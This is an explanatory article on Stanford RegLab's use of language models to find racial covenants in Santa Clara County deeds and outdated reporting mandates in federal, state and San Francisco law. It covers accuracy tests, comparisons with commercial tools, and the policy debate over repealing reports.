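The final version counts roughly 8,600 deeds with racial covenants, up from about 7,500 in the earlier version. The first dates from 1907 and the last from 1974, though most of those after 1970 are older deeds filed again for reference. The county recorded over 600 in 1928 alone. The number fell by nearly 75% after *Shelley*.

Ten developers appear responsible for roughly a third of the covenants. One of them, Thomas Herschbach, accounts for 169 deeds. Joseph Eichler, who built about 2,700 homes in Palo Alto, refused to use racial covenants, and Surani and colleagues suggest that other developers could have done the same. The comparison is imperfect because Eichler built most of his homes after *Shelley* made covenants unenforceable.

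Most covenants from before 1915 named the groups they excluded, while the vast majority of later ones allowed only white people. The covenants that named specific groups barred Black people as often as Asian people, although the 1930 census counted only 536 Black residents in the county, compared with about 5,100 Chinese and Japanese residents.

Oak Hill Cemetery in San Jose sold at least 50 burial plots reserved for white people. The first sale was in 1925, when the city still owned the land. Historians usually describe covenants as private discrimination that replaced public discrimination, but this case has elements of both. The city's role is not clear-cut, since an association ran the cemetery under contract and sold the plots.

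Counting deeds understates how many homes had a covenant, because one document can cover a whole neighbourhood. A single covenant restricted all 196 homes in Palo Alto's Southgate neighbourhood. For the 2025 version, the researchers found 412 of these neighbourhood covenants from before 1950 and counted 18,871 lots on the matching maps. Another 1,293 deeds covered a total of 5,354 lots, and 5,612 covenants covered one lot each. Removing 5,315 duplicates left 24,522 lots. The 1950 census recorded 92,315 homes in the county, so about 27%, or one in four, had a covenant. In the final version, Surani and colleagues raised the estimate to one in three.

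This method divides lots by homes, and the two don't always match. An apartment building puts several homes on one lot, which would make the true share higher than the estimate. Lots still empty in 1950 and expired covenants would make it lower. The researchers thought they had probably undercounted, and called one in four closer to a lower bound. But the county's population more than doubled in the 1950s, so many of the lots on those maps may still have been empty in 1950. It is safer to treat both figures as rough estimates than as minimums.

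### Limits and use elsewhere

The system may miss covenants that do not mention race. In 1927 the Michigan Supreme Court accepted that a Detroit covenant barred African Americans, although its wording excluded only buyers who "would be injurious to the locality". AB 1466 also covers clauses based on religion, family status and other protected traits, which the team did not search for. The county still had to search its handwritten deeds and everything after 1980, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers use AI to map racial covenants within Santa Clara County* (2024).

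Some people object to mass redaction. Carol Rose, a legal scholar who has written extensively on covenants, compared deleting the clauses to Stalin erasing a rival from the record. Surani and colleagues agree with her about laws that only delete the clauses, but answer that AB 1466 preserves the originals and that their search made it possible to map the covenants for the public.

Surani told San José Spotlight, for its article *Los Gatos resident aims to erase racist language*, that his own apartment once had a covenant. He also questioned whether redacting a covenant achieves anything if "no one's around to see it", and said that community awareness was vital.

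Volunteer projects are better at raising that awareness. Thousands of people have read deeds for Mapping Prejudice, a project at the University of Minnesota, and Surani and colleagues accept that automation loses some of this close contact with the sources. *Augmenting Human-Centered Racial Covenant Detection and Georeferencing with Plug-and-Play NLP Pipelines* (2025) combines the two approaches, using the volunteers' labels to train a model that marks racial terms in deeds from Minnesota and Wisconsin.

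RegLab has released its model and software for free. A county needs scanned records that it can process in bulk, but Surani and colleagues believe any IT professional could run the system. They have worked with San Francisco, Yolo County and researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, and found the model performed well without more fine-tuning. That finding is their own assessment of work still under way, and in the 2025 version they advised new users to test the model on local records.

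Guzman-Lopez (2026), in *Racist language may still lurk in your property documents*, reported in October that California counties had not finished removing the language. Surani and his co-authors had meanwhile proposed similar searches for outdated requirements in statutes, and RegLab took up the idea with STARA.

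## Searching whole legal codes for outdated requirements, 2025 to 2026

A statutory survey compiles every provision in a body of law that bears on a question, such as which acts are federal crimes or which reports an agency must write. Legal publishers sell surveys that compare the fifty states. Reformers use statutory surveys to find "policy sludge", the RegLab researchers' term for outdated or cumbersome requirements that slow government down.

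Surveying a legal code takes a lot of work. *What Is the Law?* (2025), by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, describes how the US Department of Justice set out in 1982 to count federal crimes, hoping to persuade Congress to revise the criminal code. After two years, its lawyers could offer only a rough guess of about 3,000, and the official in charge later said that several lifetimes would not be enough to find the true number.

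Keyword search is the usual shortcut for finding provisions in a legal code. In the 1970s, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had Columbia students search the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, for provisions that discriminated by sex. They used 59 keywords and produced an "extensive, but not exhaustive" list.

A keyword search finds only the wording that someone thought to look for, and a broader search also returns irrelevant provisions. San Francisco's lawyers wanted a list of every city commission, including boards, councils, task forces and working groups. Those words appear thousands of times, and a reader has to work out whether each provision creates a body or merely mentions one. The reader also can't skip to one chapter, because relevant provisions can be scattered across a code. Duties to report to Congress, for example, appear in 50 of the US Code's 54 titles.

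### How STARA works

STARA uses a language model to examine provisions one at a time. Surani and Lindsey Gailmard are equal first authors on the STARA paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law in 2025.

The software first divides a code into its smallest numbered units, which are nested up to eight levels deep in one section of immigration law. It then merges or splits these units into pieces of about 1,000 words, because the researchers found that pieces under 100 words often lacked context and that the model was unreliable on pieces over 2,000 words.

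Even a piece of the right length may make little sense alone. One paragraph of the US Code consists of a phrase about "efficiencies or cost savings" from transferring agencies to "the Corporation". A general-purpose RAG system might add the neighbouring paragraphs, which don't explain it. STARA attaches headings that show where the piece sits in the code, definitions of its terms, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and later text that modifies it. Here the added text identifies "the Corporation" as the US International Development Finance Corporation and shows that the paragraph is one item in a plan the president must send to Congress. The paragraph is therefore part of a reporting requirement, although it mentions no report.

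To run a search, a user describes what counts as relevant and can add examples. A language model turns the description into detailed criteria. A keyword filter then reduces the legal code to a shortlist, typically several thousand provisions, and the model judges each one against the criteria. If a provision qualifies, the model also extracts details the user wants, such as the penalty for a crime. The report lists the accepted and rejected provisions with the model's reasons. The user can then add any mistakes as examples and run the search again.

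For the published searches, the researchers used Meta's LLaMA-3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the deeds model, but they only gave this one instructions, so another capable model could replace it.

The keyword filter brings back some of the weakness of keyword search. Users can make it very broad, or drop it and pay for the model to examine the whole code. The team also tried searching with embeddings, but that missed many of the less typical provisions.

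### Tests against lists made by people

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three subjects that already had incomplete lists. The Clerk of the House of Representatives publishes a list of the reports that agencies owe Congress. The Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, two research organisations, listed federal crimes in 2019 by searching for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". San Francisco's City Attorney had a list of commissions, 111 of which met the office's own definition of a commission and came from the texts that STARA searched.

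| Task | On the existing list | New | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress (sections of the US Code) | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes (sections of the US Code) | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The researchers measured recall against the existing lists, after checking every apparent miss by hand and dropping entries that were irrelevant, repealed or wrong. As in the deeds test, true recall may be lower. The researchers acknowledge that STARA and the people who made the lists both used keywords and may therefore have missed the same provisions.

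The team could not use the existing lists to check the new finds, so it read 50 random results from each task and found between one and three errors in each sample. For crimes, one error in 50 suggests about 40 wrong entries among the 1,983 sections found. Nearly all of them would be among the 514 new ones, since the others match the 2019 list. A sample this small can't rule out an error rate near 10%, which would leave a little over 300 correct additions. Even that would be a large improvement on the 2019 list. Counting sections doesn't answer the Justice Department's question, though, because one section can define several crimes. An earlier version of the paper gave the total as 2,305 because the team had failed to remove duplicates.

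The search for reports to Congress produced the largest numbers. In the June 2025 brief, Surani and colleagues counted more than 11,000 reporting mandates in 6,814 sections. In 2026 RegLab researchers searched the US Code again and found 8,652 unique requirements, 4,638 of them recurring. STARA doesn't merge duplicates automatically, which may explain part of the difference. The Clerk's list covers only requirements in effect during one Congress, so some of the "new" requirements not on it are probably old one-off reports rather than gaps in the list.

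Some of the recurring reports are obsolete. *A Mandatory $1 Coin Report?* (Ho, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve's annual report on presidential dollar coins, which the government stopped minting for circulation in 2011. The Federal Reserve asks every year for permission to stop producing the report.

Many other reports are hard to find. STARA identified 1,119 reports that a 2022 law requires agencies to publish, but only 42 were on the official website. The researchers looked for 55 of the missing reports elsewhere online and found 12. The others may be unpublished, or agencies may never have written them.

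For comparison, two city employees searched one part of the code for commissions and found 60% and 86% of the 35 known ones in about two hours. STARA searched the whole code and 15,833 resolutions in 20 minutes, for $0.86 of computing time. The paper estimates that a person would need 8 to 13.5 hours, at a cost of about $3,000. That is at least $220 an hour, or over $450,000 a year, so the estimate of the human cost looks too high. The $0.86 leaves out the work of building the system and reviewing its results. The saving is still large, and the deputy city attorney leading the work called STARA "outrageously helpful".

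### Other AI tools, and which parts of STARA matter

The researchers asked three commercial products to list federal crimes, ran each three times and kept the run with the best recall. Google's Gemini Deep Research found 282 provisions, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys found 113 and OpenAI's Deep Research found 84. Their recall ranged from 4% to 14%. Westlaw's tool also cited 121 provisions that do not exist, more than half of everything it returned, according to Stanford RegLab. The paper's text states that STARA found 17 times as many provisions as the best rival, but STARA's total of 1,983 is about seven times Gemini's 282, and the project's website uses the lower multiple.

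Google's and OpenAI's products gather and summarise some sources, so it isn't surprising that they failed to list nearly 2,000 provisions. Westlaw sells its tool for surveys, which makes its result more damaging.

The team started with a basic version of STARA and added components in stages to learn which parts matter. "Extraction" is the share of 50 sampled provisions for which the model gave the offence, its severity and its penalty completely and correctly.

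| Version | Precision | Recall | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute text with basic instructions | 58% | 99.0% | 28% |
| Adding detailed criteria and examples | 76% | 98.7% | 32% |
| Adding opening words of lists and later modifications | 96% | 98.4% | 70% |
| Adding headings, definitions and cross-references | 98% | 99.8% | 76% |

Recall was high from the start, because text that seems to define a crime is easy to spot. Telling crimes from civil penalties and professional discipline is harder. The biggest gain came from attaching the rest of the sentence to each fragment. Adding headings, definitions and cross-references takes more work and corrected only three more extractions in 50. It improved precision by one result in 50. The project page by Surani and colleagues gives the full system's precision as 96%, which would mean no improvement. These additions may matter more for questions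 that depend on a defined term.

### A harder test on unemployment insurance

Comparing fifty legal codes is harder than finding crimes in one. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The answers to these questions came from a survey that a team of US Department of Labor lawyers spends over six months on each year. Ho is an author of the paper, but Surani is not.

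STARA's answers matched the lawyers' on 83% of the questions, compared with 64% for Lexis+ AI and 58% for Westlaw's tool. The comparison puts Westlaw's tool at some disadvantage, because the researchers had to shorten the background to each question to fit its 300-character limit.

STARA found a provision in 181 cases where the department had recorded none. The researchers checked all 181 and found that STARA was right in 135. For example, the department's survey had omitted self-employment assistance programmes, or the laws authorising them, in five states. It had also omitted many grounds on which states can excuse people from repaying benefits. Of the remaining 46 cases, two cited a law from the wrong state and 44 were errors of reasoning. In one of these, the model misinterpreted a Michigan law about sharing information on food stamps as permission to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment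 payments. Many of the others involved expired rules still printed in the code, and the questions did not clearly exclude such rules.

After these corrections, STARA's accuracy was 92%. The researchers did not check the commercial tools' answers as fully, so this figure isn't directly comparable with theirs. In a smaller check on three questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives proved correct.

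Corrected recall was 89%, well below the near-perfect figures on the earlier tasks. STARA missed 69 provisions, about a third of them on two questions. Afane and colleagues mainly blame the optional keyword filters, which removed laws with unusual wording before they reached the model. Some of the missed provisions were in regulations, which STARA did not search in this test.

### San Francisco's reporting law

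San Francisco's codes and resolutions run to about 16 million words. RegLab and the City Attorney's Office searched them for reports that the city's laws require and found 528. The number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce grew by about 10%. But the count of older reports leaves out any that the city had since repealed.

The City Attorney's Office then asked departments which reports they still needed. In 2025 it proposed a 351-page ordinance to delete or consolidate 36% of the requirements that it could amend. One required a report every two years on newspaper racks, which the city has since removed from its streets. Another, 80 years old, required the Redevelopment Agency to report every quarter. The proposal also combined several overlapping reports on housing. City Attorney David Chiu said that without STARA his office would probably never have attempted the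 project.

By June 2026 the ordinance had grown to 362 pages, and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, postponed its vote. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, could not always tell what the ordinance changed and that the official summary left some changes out. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to understand it. She agreed that most of the changes removed outdated or cumbersome rules, but questioned some, including one about tracking whether women receive the same pay as men.

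During the two-week delay, supporters restored several requirements, including reports on sexual harassment, data sharing on domestic violence, and updates on help for small businesses. The board passed the amended ordinance 7 to 4 on 14 July, Mission Local reported, and gave final approval on 21 July. According to San Francisco Public Press, the ordinance eliminates about 140 reports, roughly a third of the regular ones in the city's code. It also replaces quarterly figures on building, health, fire and planning violations with annual ones.

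The city's surveillance technology will now be audited every five years instead of every year. Supervisor Jackie Fielder, who voted no, said the annual audit was crucial to civil liberties. Supervisor Shamann Walton objected that everyone except the public had been given a chance to comment.

### Reporting requirements in fifty states

In July 2026 RegLab extended the search to the statutes of all fifty states, more than 500 million words, in *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, by Ho, Karthik and colleagues. Surani is not one of its five authors, but the study relies on STARA and cites his paper. The researchers ran STARA without the added definitions, cross-references and parent provisions, so the accuracy figures from 2025 don't apply to this search.

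They counted only substantial written reports that a state's executive branch must publish or send to another part of state government. They found 47,305. The search found 92% of the reports on one state's own incomplete list of over 1,800. A broader definition raised that to 97% but produced more false positives.

California's total rose from about 700 in 2000 to about 3,800 in November 2025. The true growth is probably smaller, because the researchers had no old versions of the code and could not count requirements that the state had repealed. States that vote more Democratic tend to require more reports, but voting explains only 1.4% of the variation.

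About 30% of California's recurring reports may never have reached the office that tracks them. In Maryland, staff at four agencies marked nearly 20% of their recurring reports for elimination or consolidation. Ho and colleagues also collected the reports' costs, which don't closely match how useful the reports are. California's annual technology plan takes 3,500 staff hours and costs about $871,700, but people downloaded it more than 31,000 times in eight months. A quarterly report on jet fuel costs $2,251 per issue, and people download it five times a year.

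The national cost is much less certain. Starting from a 1986 figure of $240 million, the paper estimates that recurring federal reports cost agencies between $950 million and $2 billion a year. Starting instead from the 1993 estimate of $163 million cited in the 2025 brief would give a much lower total.

The work has begun to affect state policy. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes an executive order by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, telling agencies to remove outdated rules, fees and reports. RegLab supplied data for the review. New York law still requires a report on action against "subversive" teachers, a measure the Supreme Court found unconstitutional in 1967. PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI-Assisted Regulatory Overhaul to Cut Red Tape* (2026) lists lower compliance costs among the order's aims, so the review also covers rules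 for businesses. California is taking a milder approach and turning some written reports into online dashboards.

### Deciding what to repeal

Missing a provision does little harm in a project like San Francisco's, because the requirement stays in force. An omission matters more if someone treats the list as complete, for example to advise a client. Misreading a provision is also a modest risk if lawyers check each one before proposing a repeal, as San Francisco's lawyers did.

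The greater danger is that officials will cut something useful. A more accurate search can't prevent that, because whether to keep a requirement can be a political question, such as how often a city should audit its surveillance. Surani and colleagues respond that STARA only makes the search affordable, and that officials must use their own expertise to decide what to change or keep. Ho and colleagues likewise say that some reports are valuable, such as the federal jobs report.

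They are right about who should decide, but those people need enough time. City lawyers and departments consulted at length over San Francisco's proposal, but Calvillo said she had two days to review and summarise it. The two-week delay was enough to save several reports, which suggests that a slower process might have saved others. When AI makes it easy to find hundreds of candidates for repeal, it is tempting to put them all in one bill. Calvillo's remedy, which would have little downside, is to send such bills back to be split into "bite-sized ordinances".

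Officials also need better evidence of which reports matter. Better Cities Project's *When Government Reports Become the Problem* says that San Francisco overstated evictions by about 1,600 in a 2023 housing report, and takes the failure to catch the error before publication as a sign that almost nobody was reading the report. The error is better evidence of poor checking by staff, because the public can't read a report before it is published. Missing reports don't clearly show that a requirement is unnecessary either. After an audit found that a quarter of Kansas City's special improvement districts had not filed annual reports, the city council tightened the rules.

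RegLab's model law for states would require cost estimates for new reports and create a public archive of finished ones. It would also end each requirement after five years unless the legislature renewed it. This would stop obsolete duties from piling up, but a useful report could also lapse because nobody acted, which is in some tension with the principle that officials should judge each report.
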